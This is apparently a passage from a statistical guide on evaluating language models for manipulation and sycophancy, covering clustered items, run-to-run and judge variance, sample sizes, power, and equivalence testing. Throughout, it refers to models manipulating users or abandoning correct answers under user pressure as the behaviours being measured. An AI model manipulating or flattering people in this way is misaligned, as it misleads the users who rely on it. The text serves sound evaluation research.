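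A multilevel model estimates the overall rate and the spread between clusters at the same time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* includes a Bayesian version for yes-or-no scores. Each cluster has its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate, and a parameter d controls how tightly the cluster rates bunch. In this model r equals 1/(1 + d), so d = 1 corresponds to the correlation of 0.5 in the example above. In simulations with small, clustered sets, the Bayesian model gave the intended coverage, while ordinary and clustered standard errors did not. As in the paper's simulations of unrelated items, the data came from the model that the Bayesian method assumes, which favours that method. With only a few clusters, the data contain little information about d, so its prior strongly influences the interval.

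Multilevel models can also handle items that belong to two clusters at once. In *RealityTest*, each answer belongs both to a scenario and to a question that recurs in other scenarios, and the analysis includes one random effect for scenario and another for question.

### Are the topics a random sample?

Miller's formula assumes that the clusters are independent draws from a larger population. That is a reasonable approximation for hundreds of reading passages, but it is harder to defend for a manipulation study with three topics chosen because they seemed important.

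Suppose a model manipulates on 10%, 20% and 30% of the items in three topics, with 100 otherwise unrelated items in each. If the topics are fixed, meaning the study is only about those three, the average rate is 20% with an interval of 16% to 24%. If they are a random sample of all the topics on which the model might manipulate people, the study has three observations. With the multiplier of 4.30, the interval is then −5% to 45%, which is too wide to be useful.

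Both calculations are correct, but they support different claims. The first supports the claim that the model manipulates on about a fifth of items like these in these three topics. It does not measure how much the rate would change on a fourth topic. In the sycophancy results of Ping and colleagues, questions about risk factors and how common a disease is produced sycophantic answers 16.6% of the time, while the other four categories ranged from 1.8% to 5.5%. A test that left out the first category would have made the models look much less sycophantic.

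One difficulty with treating topics as random is that researchers usually pick them by hand, as they do items. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests how well models defend against AI-generated social engineering, resamples its 20 families of scenarios as whole clusters. It says the resulting intervals describe variation across these constructed families and don't guarantee anything about real deployments. *RealityTest* treats scenarios and questions as random, because so many others are possible, and models and languages as fixed.

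Whether to treat topics as random or fixed usually depends on how many there are. With a few dozen, treating them as random gives a usable interval and supports a cautious claim about similar topics. If there are only three, it is better to treat them as fixed, report each topic's result separately and limit the conclusion to those three. For example, if a newer model manipulates more on vaccines, pensions and immigration, that is evidence about those topics, and a claim about manipulation in general would need more of them.

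## How much does the score move when the same model is tested again?

A model that manipulates on 20 of 100 items in one run may manipulate on 17 or 24 in the next, even though neither the model nor the items have changed. This run-to-run variance adds to the error from the choice of items. Researchers can measure it only by running the test more than once.

### Why the answers change

Most of the variation is intentional. A language model builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. Raising the temperature setting makes unlikely tokens more common, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable one. One different token early on can lead to a very different answer.

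At temperature 0 the same prompt should always produce the same text, but it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the sum of a long list depends slightly on the order of the additions. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change that order, so one user's result depends on how busy the server is. The effect is tiny, but it can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable.

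To see how often this happens, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. It received 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers had the same first 102 tokens. Then, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the company changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical.

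The fix slows the model down. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26, or about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for its own version. That version also lets users set a seed (the number that starts the random draws) for each request, so that answers above temperature 0 repeat as well.

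Hardware can also change the score. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran the same models on five computer clusters, and one model's score on 30 competition maths questions varied by up to 8%. Researchers who test through a company's servers usually can't control the hardware, but they can keep their runs close together in time, since a provider may also update a model without changing its name.

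A fixed seed and deterministic software let other researchers reproduce a score exactly, but they don't make it more accurate. The seed determines which of many possible sets of answers the model gives, and repeating the run with the same seed produces the same set.

### Separating the items from the answers

Suppose each item has its own probability x of drawing a manipulative answer from the model. Miller divides the variance of the score into two parts:

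Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Var(x) measures how much x differs from item to item, and it comes from the choice of items. For one item, σ² is the variance of a single answer, which is x(1 − x) for a yes-or-no score. E[σ²] is the average of σ² over all items, and it comes from randomness in the answers.

For yes-or-no scores, the variance between items and the variance in answers to the same item add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall rate. The ordinary standard error is therefore the same however the variance is split between the two. At a 20% rate with 100 unrelated items, it is 4 points. The split does affect how much the score moves when the same items are run again. If every item has a 20% chance of a manipulative answer, all the variance comes from the answers, and scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 4 points. If 20 items always draw out manipulation and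 the other 80 never do, every run gives exactly 20%.

In the second case, a developer could truthfully report that the score was the same in all ten runs, yet another 100 items of the same kind could easily have given 16% or 24%. The standard deviation across runs is therefore appropriate only for claims about those exact items.

Two runs are enough for a rough estimate of both parts of the variance. If the model manipulates on an item with probability x, two independent answers to that item get different scores with probability 2x(1 − x). Half the share of items with different scores therefore estimates E[σ²], the average variance within an item. If the model manipulates on 20% of 100 items and the two runs differ on 12 of them, E[σ²] is about 0.06. The total variance is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, which leaves about 0.10 for Var(x), the variance between items. The standard deviation between runs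 is √(0.06/100), or about 2.4 percentage points.

### What resampling buys

Resampling means collecting K answers to each item and averaging them. It divides the second part of the variance by K and leaves the first part alone:

Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

Miller considers a case where the probabilities x are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6, so randomness in the answers causes two thirds of the variance. The table compares this case with the example above, where that share is three eighths.

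| Answers per item (K) | Variance left in Miller's case | Standard error in Miller's case, 100 items | Standard error in the 20% example, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 2 | 67% | 4.1 points | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 50% | 3.5 points | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 40% | 3.2 points | 3.3 points |
| Unlimited | 33% | 2.9 points | 3.2 points |

Most of the reduction in variance comes from the first few answers to each question. In Miller's case, a second answer removes a third of the variance and four answers remove half, but no number of answers can remove more than two thirds. In the other example, the limit is 37.5%.

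New items reduce both parts, so they are the better use of a fixed number of answers. In Miller's case, 400 items with one answer each give a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 3.5 points for 100 items with four answers each. But someone has to write and check each new item, while another answer may cost a fraction of a cent. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give a formula for the most economical number of answers:

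K = √((E[σ²] / Var(x)) × (cost of an item / cost of an answer))

With the values from the 20% example and an item that costs 30 times as much as an answer, K is √(0.6 × 30), or about 4. In a manipulation test, the cost of an answer should include the cost of having the judge read it.

Resampling can also lead analysts to underestimate the standard error. With 100 items and 10 answers each, an analyst might put n = 1,000 into the standard error formula, which in Miller's case gives 1.6 points instead of the correct 3.2. That formula assumes independent answers, but answers to the same item share its probability x and so form a cluster. The simplest remedy is to average the answers to each item, then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages.

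Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of this mistake by running 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and treating each model's 495 results as independent. For a typical model, the resulting interval was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems. It was about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about only those 99 problems, because the calculation included stable differences between problems as random variation.

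### Why a lower temperature is no cure

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the random variation, but Miller advises against using it just to make a small test more precise. He recommends it only when the researcher wants to know how the model behaves at temperature 0.

Setting the temperature to zero may only move the variation from the answers to the items. In a test with one-token, yes-or-no answers, an item that drew a "yes" 60% of the time would then draw it every time, and an item at 40% would never draw it. In Miller's example, where the items' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every probability becomes 0 or 1, and the variance across items, Var(x), rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The variance of a single run's score stays the same, but resampling can no longer reduce it, so the lowest variance that a test with a given number of items can reach triples.

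Testing at temperature 0 can also bias the score. If the items' probabilities are spread evenly between one third and 1, their average is 67%, but at temperature 0 three quarters of the items round up to 1 and the rest round down to 0, so the score is 75%. For rare behaviours, the score is usually too low. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, a study of sycophancy tests, point out that if a model gives in to the user on 20% of attempts, its most likely answer is still to hold firm, so its sycophancy score at temperature 0 is 0%. A manipulation test could likewise miss behaviour that people would encounter when using the model at its normal temperature.

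Temperature can also change how well a model performs. In the maths tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, accuracy varied by up to 15% as they raised the temperature from 0 to 1. If testers run an older model and a newer one at different temperatures, a difference in scores could therefore come from the model, the temperature or both. Some services don't let testers match the settings. Zhou and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini didn't accept a temperature setting.

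When the answer is a single token, Miller recommends reading the model's probability for that token directly, which gives x without sampling. This rarely works for manipulation, because the behaviour usually shows only in a longer text, so resampling at the normal temperature remains the practical choice.

### How large the variation is in practice

Published measurements of run-to-run variance seem to disagree. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small models 20 times each at temperature 0.8, on maths sets of 30, 40 and 500 questions. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, the largest on the two small sets. The 15-point figure can't be a standard deviation, because the score on 30 independent yes-or-no questions has a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points. It is probably the gap between the best and worst of the 20 runs, which would correspond to a standard deviation of about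 4 points.

*Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on six Arabic-centred language models, gives much lower figures. The developers ran each model three times on each test, changing only the seed. Almost 90% of the results had a standard deviation below 1 point. On the least stable test, which had 100 questions about long documents, the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points across the models and reached a maximum of 4.2. A single standard deviation from three runs is a crude estimate. The true value could plausibly be half as large or six times as large, so the averages across models are more informative.

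Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) report almost no variation between runs in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*. Their benchmark, SYCON-Bench, puts models under pressure from a simulated user over five turns. In one of its three scenarios, where the user's question contains a false assumption, they ran two models with three seeds and compared the outputs item by item. On average, two runs of the same model agreed on 92% to 94% of outputs, which the paper describes as "near 1.0".

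High agreement can be misleading when the behaviour is rare. A model that manipulated at random, with a 4% chance on each item, would also agree with itself on 92% of items. Agreement also has to be converted before it can be compared with a standard deviation. If each output is a yes-or-no verdict, disagreement on 6% to 8% of outputs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points on the scenario's 200 questions.

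Zhou and colleagues found that even unlimited repeat runs would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. On average, 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs, so there was little randomness to average out. They used a temperature of 0.3 and warn that results would probably vary more at higher temperatures.

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in test set size. Random variation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so multiplying each standard deviation by √(n/100) estimates what it would be on a 100-item set.

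| Source | Test | Reported result | Approximate standard deviation between runs on 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 30 or 40 maths questions, 20 runs | Standard deviation of 5 points (lower figure) | 3 points |
| *Jais 3* | 100 questions on long documents, 3 runs | Standard deviation of 3.1 points | 3.1 points |
| Hong and colleagues | 200 questions with false assumptions, 3 runs | 92% to 94% agreement | 2 points |
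| Zhou and colleagues | 99 programming problems, 5 runs | Intervals at most 14% narrower (median model) | 2.5 points at most |

These conversions are rough, but they suggest that the score from one run of 100 items typically has a standard deviation of 2 or 3 points around the model's long-run average on those items. The standard deviation can be at most 5 points, and it will be well below 2 if most items always give the same result. Two runs of the same model typically differ from each other by more than either differs from the average. With a standard deviation of 3 points, about 6% of such pairs would differ by at least 8 points, which is the gap between 20 and 28 manipulative answers in 100.

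None of the four studies measured manipulation, and the two with the most variation used small models or very hard questions. The only reliable way to find out how much a manipulation test's score varies is to run that test again. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least 10 runs on small sets. Averaging 10 runs would reduce a standard deviation of 5 points to 1.6, but a set of 30 items would still have the error from the choice of items, which is 5.3 points in Miller's evenly spread case.

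### Changed answers without pressure

Random variation is a particular problem for tests that count changed answers. In many sycophancy tests, the evaluator asks a question, objects to the model's answer, and records whether the model abandons it, but some answers would have changed without the objection.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, independently on each attempt. If its first answer is right, its second will be wrong 20% of the time, even without any pressure. So if 30% of right answers become wrong after an objection, the objection accounts for only 10 of those 30 percentage points.

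Across a set of questions, the share of right answers that turn wrong by chance is E[σ²] divided by the average accuracy. In Miller's evenly spread case this is (1/6)/(1/2), or one third. If a model is always right on 80% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, its accuracy is 80%, but none of its answers change by chance. The number of chance changes therefore can't be predicted from accuracy alone, and a test needs a control condition without pressure to measure them.

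Repeating the question in a new conversation as a control probably overstates how often answers change by chance, because in the real test the model's first answer stays in the conversation and the model may repeat it for consistency. A closer control keeps the first answer and replaces the objection with a neutral request for a final answer. The effect of pressure is the difference between how often answers change after the objection and how often they change after the neutral request.

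The control matters even more when comparing model generations. If a newer model answers more consistently, the share of its answers that change by chance might fall from 20% to 5%. The raw count of changed answers would then fall, and the newer model would look less sycophantic even if objections affected both models equally.

Gupta and colleagues audited SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark with objections at four levels of strength, from a simple challenge to a made-up citation. Their audit can't show how many of the changed answers are due to chance, because every condition, even the "baseline", includes an objection from the user. It did find that the wording of the objections has an effect, which matters for the design of any control.

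SycEval reports that models are more sycophantic when the user objects before the model answers than afterwards, and attributes the gap to timing. But at the two weakest levels of objection, only the earlier objection names a specific alternative answer. Gupta and colleagues added the missing condition, a later objection that also names an answer. Naming an answer raised the share of responses that matched the user's claim by 14 to 49 percentage points across five combinations of model and question format. With naming held equal, models gave in less often to the earlier objection in three of the five combinations, the reverse of SycEval's result. A no-pressure control could mislead in the same way if it differed from the test condition in more than the pressure.

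The audit also shows how well resampling controls run-to-run variance. Gupta and colleagues collected 20 answers per item at temperature 0.7, then repeated the whole of one condition, with 82 items and one small model, using new random draws. The effect of naming was 14.1 points in the first run and 13.5 in the second, and the effect of timing was 20.2 and 21.0. They did not repeat the three conditions in which the timing effect reversed.

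Both runs used the same 82 items, so their close agreement doesn't show how much the score depends on the choice of items. Another result in the audit shows that this choice can matter. Moving an instruction about answer format from the objection to the question raised the rate at which one model gave in by 14.3 points across 42 items (p = 0.085). On the 36 of those items that a second model had also answered correctly, the increase was 19.0 points (p = 0.046). Leaving out six items raised the estimate by nearly 5 points and brought the p-value below the conventional 0.05 threshold, even with 20 answers per item.

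### Noise from the judge

When a judge scores the answers, part of the run-to-run variance comes from the judge. Even a strict automatic check can add some. Zhou and colleagues used a programming site that rejects code that runs too slowly, and identical code can pass on one submission and fail on the next. Their analysis can't separate this variation from the models' randomness, so it counts both as the models' variance.

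Having an LLM judge score the same text twice directly tests how much its scoring varies. When Yorke did this with GPT-4.1, 21.2% of the outcomes changed. If each outcome has two possible values, the variance per item is half that share, or 0.106. Over 500 items, this gives a standard deviation between runs of about 1.5 points, which is consistent with the small change in the overall score. On 100 items, the same judge would add a standard deviation of 3.3 points, as much as the models' own randomness in the studies above.

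To separate the two sources, researchers can collect two answers to each item and have the judge score each answer twice. If the two scores for the same answer disagree 8% of the time, the variance from the judge is half of that, 0.04. If single scores for two different answers to the same item disagree 20% of the time, the judge and the model together contribute half of that, 0.10, so the model contributes 0.06. At an overall manipulation rate of 30%, the total variance is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, and the remaining 0.11 comes from differences between items.

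With 100 items, one answer to each and one reading of each answer by the judge, the standard error is 4.6 points. Having the judge read every answer twice lowers it to 4.4, while collecting a second answer to each item and having the judge read each answer once lowers it to 4.0. The second answer helps more because it averages out the randomness of both the model and the judge. Extra readings make sense mainly when answers are hard to produce, as with long simulated conversations, or when the judge is very inconsistent.

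*Jais 3* reports running its judges at temperature 0 and states that they therefore add no sampling variation. That is roughly right, apart from the rounding effects described by Thinking Machines Lab, but temperature 0 hides a judge's uncertainty instead of removing it. If a judge would call a borderline text manipulative on 55% of sampled readings, at temperature 0 it will probably do so every time, which makes the verdict consistent but no more likely to be right.

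A judge model's rate of agreement with human labels can limit how often it could disagree with itself. Hong and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human labels on 100 conversations in each of their three scenarios. In the debate scenario, where the model defends a stated position, agreement was 98.4%. If two readings by the judge each match the same labels that often, they can differ from each other on at most 3.2% of verdicts. In the false-assumption scenario, agreement was 81.0%, so two readings could differ on up to 38% of verdicts. Finding the actual rate would require a second reading.

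Human judges are also inconsistent. In the audit by Gupta and colleagues, four annotators labelled 48 responses without seeing the LLM judge's verdicts. On the 38 complete responses, the average kappa between annotators was 0.63, and the kappa between the judge and their majority was 0.70. When the judge disagreed with the majority, it nearly always marked a correct response as incorrect. This error was about equal in all conditions, so it mostly cancels out when conditions are compared, but it would remain in a single model's score.

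Having a judge score the same answers repeatedly can't reveal an error that it makes every time. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) describes a related problem, in which a change of wording makes every item easier at once. A judge whose instructions define manipulation too broadly would raise every model's score in the same way. Generalizability theory, a statistical method for dividing variance among its sources, can separate such shared shifts from noise. It requires a crossed design, in which the judge scores every answer under every version of its instructions.

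Judges and prompts, like topics, can be treated as random or fixed, and Li and Ni suggest deciding which before the analysis. If the result is stated for a particular judge or prompt, as in "manipulation as scored by GPT-4.1", each judge or prompt needs its own result. If it isn't, and any judge or prompt could stand in for another, the analyst should average over several. Averaging in the wrong place can hide a disagreement. In one of their comparisons, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no worked examples and lost by 16.6 points when it contained two, but the average of the two settings showed only that Qwen2-1.5B was ahead. A comparison of two model generations could go wrong in the same way if one judge scored the newer model as more manipulative and another scored it as less so.

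## How many items does it take to tell two models apart?

Suppose a newer model's true manipulation rate is 28% and an older model's is 20%. A test with 100 separate items per model will usually miss the increase. The standard error of the difference is 6 points, so the observed gap must reach about 12 points to be significant at the 0.05 level. With a true gap of 8 points, random variation produces an observed gap that large in about 26% of tests.

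That 26% is the test's statistical power, the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test detects with that power. Estimates follow a bell curve around the true difference, and 80% of them fall above the point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% of estimates to clear the threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. With 100 separate items per model, that is about 17 points.

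Adding items would lower this figure, as would a better analysis of the existing items if both models answered the same ones.

### Comparing the models item by item

An item that tempts one model to manipulate will often tempt the other, so much of the luck in the choice of items cancels out of the difference between their scores. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by calculating the score difference d on each item and treating those differences as the data. Its standard error, as Miller gives it, is

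SE(paired) = √(Var(d)/n)

In an extreme case from University of Edinburgh course notes, one model's error is 0.1 lower than another's on every one of 1,000 test cases. The first model is clearly better, even if each model's average error has a standard error of 0.5.

For yes-or-no scores, d is +1 when only the newer model manipulates, −1 when only the older one does, and 0 when they behave alike. The scores of 20 and 28 in 100 could come from this pattern:

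| | Newer model manipulates | Newer model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Older model manipulates** | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| **Older model does not** | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| **Total** | 28 | 72 | 100 |

The models differ on 16 items, so Var(d) is 0.16 − 0.08² = 0.154 and the standard error is 3.9 points instead of 6.0. The 95% interval for the increase is then about 0 to +16 points instead of −4 to +20.

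McNemar's test uses only the 16 items on which the models differ, called discordant pairs, because the other 84 carry no information about which model is worse. If the models had the same true rate, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way. Here the split is 12 to 4. The exact version of the test gives the probability that 16 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly, which is p = 0.077. An approximate version divides the squared difference between the two counts by the number of discordant pairs, (12 − 4)²/16 = 4, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution, which gives p = 0.046.

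*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot replies, uses a version of the test with a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the gap before squaring it. For this table the corrected p-value is 0.080. The mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, gives 0.049. The increase is therefore significant under only two of the four versions. The versions can also disagree on a much larger test. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* describes a gap of 0.46 points between two open-weight models on 10,042 questions, for which the approximate test gives p = 0.049 and the exact test gives 0.054.

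In that paper's simulations with 500 items, every version had a false-alarm rate close to 5%, but the exact and corrected versions had slightly less power (a median of 76%, against 79% for the others). Chandrahas's *evalci* library uses the exact test below 25 discordant pairs and the corrected one above. Any of these choices is defensible if the analyst makes it before seeing the p-values. In the example, the evidence for an increase is borderline with every version.

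The exact test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level with fewer than six discordant pairs. Even when all the pairs go the same way, five give p = 0.0625, while six give p = 0.031. A 50-item set often produces fewer than six discordant pairs when both models rarely manipulate.

Pairing helps more when the models behave more similarly. If the two models in the example had overlapped only as often as chance predicts, on about 6 items instead of 16, they would have differed on 36 items and the standard error would have been 6.0 points, the same as without pairing. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' scores on individual questions in popular tests, and the correlation in the table above is 0.58. The popular tests mostly measure knowledge and skill, and manipulation scores could be less closely related, for example if a company had trained its newer model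 against one kind of manipulation but not others.

Pairing doesn't remove the randomness in each model's answers, which is independent between the models. It also requires each model's result on every item. Chandrahas had to compare the nine MMLU models as if each had answered different questions, because only their average scores were public. A paired analysis might have found more of the gaps significant.

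### The sample-size formula

Miller's formula for the number of items in a paired comparison is

n = (z(α/2) + z(β))² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of independent items.
- δ is the true difference the test should detect, written as a proportion, so 3 points is 0.03.
- α is the accepted rate of false alarms. For 5%, z(α/2) is 1.96.
- β is the accepted probability of missing the difference. For 80% power β is 20%, and z(β) is 0.84.
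- ω² is the variance, across items, of the difference between the two models' underlying probabilities. It equals Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B), so it shrinks as the models behave more alike.
- σ²_A and σ²_B are the average variances of a single answer from model A and model B, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers collected per item.

Turned round, the formula gives the minimum detectable effect of a set whose size is already fixed:

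δ = (z(α/2) + z(β)) × √((ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / n)

Because δ is squared in the first formula, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many items.

Miller's worked example contains an arithmetic slip. Both models have the evenly spread probabilities of the resampling example, with a variance of 1/12, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The covariance is then 1/24, and

ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12

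Miller's paper gives 1/9, which would be correct if the correlation were one third. In February 2026, its public record still listed only the original version from November 2024, which contains this error.

The error makes the paper's sample sizes too large. Suppose a test should detect a 3-point difference, and the answers have no randomness because the analyst reads the model's probabilities directly. The formula gives 2.80² × (1/12) / 0.03², or about 727 items, while the paper gives 969. Miller's second calculation uses 198 items and sampled yes-or-no answers, for which σ² is 1/6 per model. Going from one answer per item to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from about 12.9 points to 6.8, while the paper gives 13.2 and 7.5.

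Miller concludes from the example that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. The corrected figure would relax that advice only where probabilities can be read directly, which is rare in manipulation tests. Under the same assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 3,630 items with one sampled answer per item and about 1,020 with ten. Few manipulation sets have that many independent items, so most can't detect a difference that small.

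For yes-or-no scores with one answer per item, the expression in brackets is almost equal to the share of items on which the two models differ. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of video question-answering systems, therefore simplifies the minimum detectable effect to 2.80 × √(share/n). With 500 items, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 points if the models differ on 5% of items and 6.9 points if they differ on 30%. A test that is large enough to compare one pair of models can therefore be too small for another.

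Researchers usually estimate these variances from a pilot test, and a small pilot gives only rough estimates. If two models differ on 16 of 100 pilot items, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 500 items. But the 95% interval for the share of differing items runs from 10% to 24%, so the test could need anywhere from about 320 to 770 items, and planning for the upper end is safer.

### What sets of 50 to 1,000 items can detect

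The table below applies the inverse formula to a common case in manipulation tests, where both models manipulate on about 20% of items. As in the earlier resampling example, the variance between items is 0.10 and the variance of the answers to an item is 0.06. The correlation between the models' underlying probabilities is 0.5, the items are independent, and the test has 80% power at the 0.05 level.

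| Items per model | Different items, one answer each | Same items, one answer each | Same items, ten answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22 points | 19 points | 13 points |
| 100 | 16 points | 13 points | 9 points |
| 200 | 11 points | 9 points | 7 points |
| 500 | 7 points | 6 points | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 5 points | 4 points | 3 points |

An increase from 20% to 28% is smaller than every figure in the 100-item row. With one answer per item, a paired test needs more than 200 items to detect it reliably.

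The assumptions behind these figures imply a correlation of about 0.3 between the two models' single answers to an item, which is the low end of Anthropic's range. At 0.7, the figures in the middle column would be about a third smaller. If the items come in clusters, each figure is multiplied by the square root of the design effect for the score differences, so a design effect of 4 doubles it. The rows for 50 and 100 items are also too optimistic. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* shows that bell-curve methods understate the uncertainty in sets this small. An increase of 20 points would also push the newer model's rate towards 50%, where scores vary more, and this alone raises the top left figure from 22 points to about 25.

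Wang gives lower figures for a coding test with 164 questions and an accuracy of 50%. An observed gap reaches p < 0.05 at about 12 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 if the analyst also averages many answers per question. But a test detects a true difference of that size only about half the time. For 80% power, the true difference must be 43% larger, or about 17, 11, and 3 to 6 points.

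Wang's figures also show why resampling helps a comparison more than it helps a single score. Pairing removes much of the variance between items, so randomness in the answers makes up more of what remains. That randomness was usually the larger part in the tests Wang examined, but they all measured whether answers were correct, and Wang leaves open whether the pattern holds for other kinds of test. With a single run of each system, the order can easily come out wrong. In *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025), the best of ten reasoning methods beat its nearest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs.

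Leaderboard data suggest that pairing roughly halves the number of items a test needs. *Resolution Diagnostics* compared five open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tests, for a total of 40 pairs of scores. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one (range 1.33 to 5.39). The paper attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, whose published sample-size formula is paired. It also warns about a shortcut that adjusts a sample-size formula for correlation but leaves out the second model's variance. To separate a 65% score from a 60% one at a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 items instead of the correct 1,028.

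Even with pairing, the tests lacked 80% power to detect 11 of the 40 gaps. These were all seven gaps of 2 points or less and four of the ten between 2 and 5 points. Manipulation sets are usually much smaller than these tests, so the smallest gap they can detect with that power will usually be larger.

### Why weak tests exaggerate

A significant result from a weak test probably overstates the difference. Suppose the newer model's true manipulation rate is 3 points higher and the standard error of the difference is 6 points. The observed gap must reach about 12 points to be significant, so the test can detect this increase only when chance makes it look at least four times too large. Chance can also produce a significant result in the wrong direction, making the more manipulative model look safer.

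In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call these errors Type M (magnitude) and Type S (sign). The table shows both for a test with a standard error of 6 points.

| True increase | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Average size of a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 8% | 9% | 14 points (4.8 times the truth) |
| 8 points | 26% | 0.2% | 15 points (1.9 times) |
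| 17 points | 81% | almost none | 19 points (1.1 times) |

In a small test, the average significant gap is almost the same whether the true increase is 3 points or 8. The size of a significant gap is therefore a poor guide to the true size, and a repeat of the test will usually find a smaller gap. With enough power, the average significant gap is only slightly larger than the true one.

The calculation needs a plausible true difference from outside the test, such as the changes between earlier model generations. Using the observed gap makes the calculation circular, because that gap is the number in doubt. If a gap that just reaches p = 0.05 were exactly the true difference, a repeat of the test would be significant only half the time, whatever the models or the items. The University of Virginia Library's guide to the method notes that researchers often assume effects that are too large when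 they plan a study. Their samples are then too small, which leads to more exaggerated results for the next study to rely on.

Gelman and Carlin recommend these calculations both before and after collecting data. Gelman (2016) wrote that he wouldn't typically use them himself, because he prefers not to summarise results by statistical significance. Lakens (2025) contrasts this with the firmer advice in the original paper. The objection matters less to someone reading manipulation results, because developers and journalists still tend to treat a significant change as a finding and an insignificant one as nothing, and this filter causes the exaggeration. A reader who thinks a true change of 3 to 8 points is plausible can reasonably conclude that a reported jump of 15 points from 100 items per model is about two to five times the true change.

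### Showing that two models are alike

Weak tests also give false reassurance. Under the assumptions of the sample-size table, a test with 50 shared items and one answer per item from each model would miss a true increase of 10 points about two times in three. A developer could run that test, find no significant increase and report that the new model is no more manipulative than the old one. *Resolution Diagnostics* likewise argues that a leaderboard gap too small for the test to detect does not show that two models are equal.

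An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The analyst first sets a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, in either direction. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin, each at the 5% level. Both tests reject when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% because each test puts 5% in one tail.

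Suppose a developer sets a margin of 5 points and gives both models the same 400 items. The older model manipulates on 80 items (20%) and the newer one on 84 (21%). Both manipulate on 52 of the same items, so the older model alone manipulates on 28 and the newer model alone on 32. The models therefore differ on 60 items, or 15%, which gives a standard error of √(0.15/400), or 1.9 points. The 90% interval for the difference is 1 ± 1.645 × 1.9, or about −2.2 to +4.2 points. This lies within ±5 points, so the developer can claim that the two models are equivalent within that margin.

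The same percentages from 100 items would not support that claim. If the older model manipulated on 20 items and the newer one on 21, and their results differed on 15, the standard error would be 3.9 points and the interval would run from −5.4 to +7.4. The difference would be far from significant, but the test would also fail to show equivalence, so the right conclusion would be that the set is too small to answer the question. A developer hoping to find no increase benefits from a small, noisy set in an ordinary significance test, but not in an equivalence test, where noise makes that result harder to obtain.

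Showing that two models are equivalent takes about as many items as detecting a difference the size of the margin. If the models differ on 15% of items and the true difference is zero, a test with 80% power needs about 514 items for a margin of 5 points and 1,428 for a margin of 3 points. Both numbers rise if the newer model is truly 1 point worse. A developer who wants to claim only that the new model is no more manipulative than the old one needs fewer items, because only the upper end of the interval has to stay below the margin.

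The result depends on the margin, which no formula can determine. With 400 items and a margin of 3 points, the example above would have failed. A margin of 5 points would allow the newer model to manipulate a quarter more often if the older model manipulates on 20% of items, and more than three times as often if the older model manipulates on 2%. The developer has to set the margin before seeing the data, because a margin chosen afterwards can be made wide enough to fit almost any result.

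In a large test, a difference can be significant and still lie inside the margin. If the same models scored 20% and 21% on 10,000 items and had different results on 15% of them, the increase would be significant (p = 0.01), with a 90% interval of 0.4 to 1.6 points. The newer model would be slightly more manipulative, but the developer had decided in advance that a difference this small would not matter.

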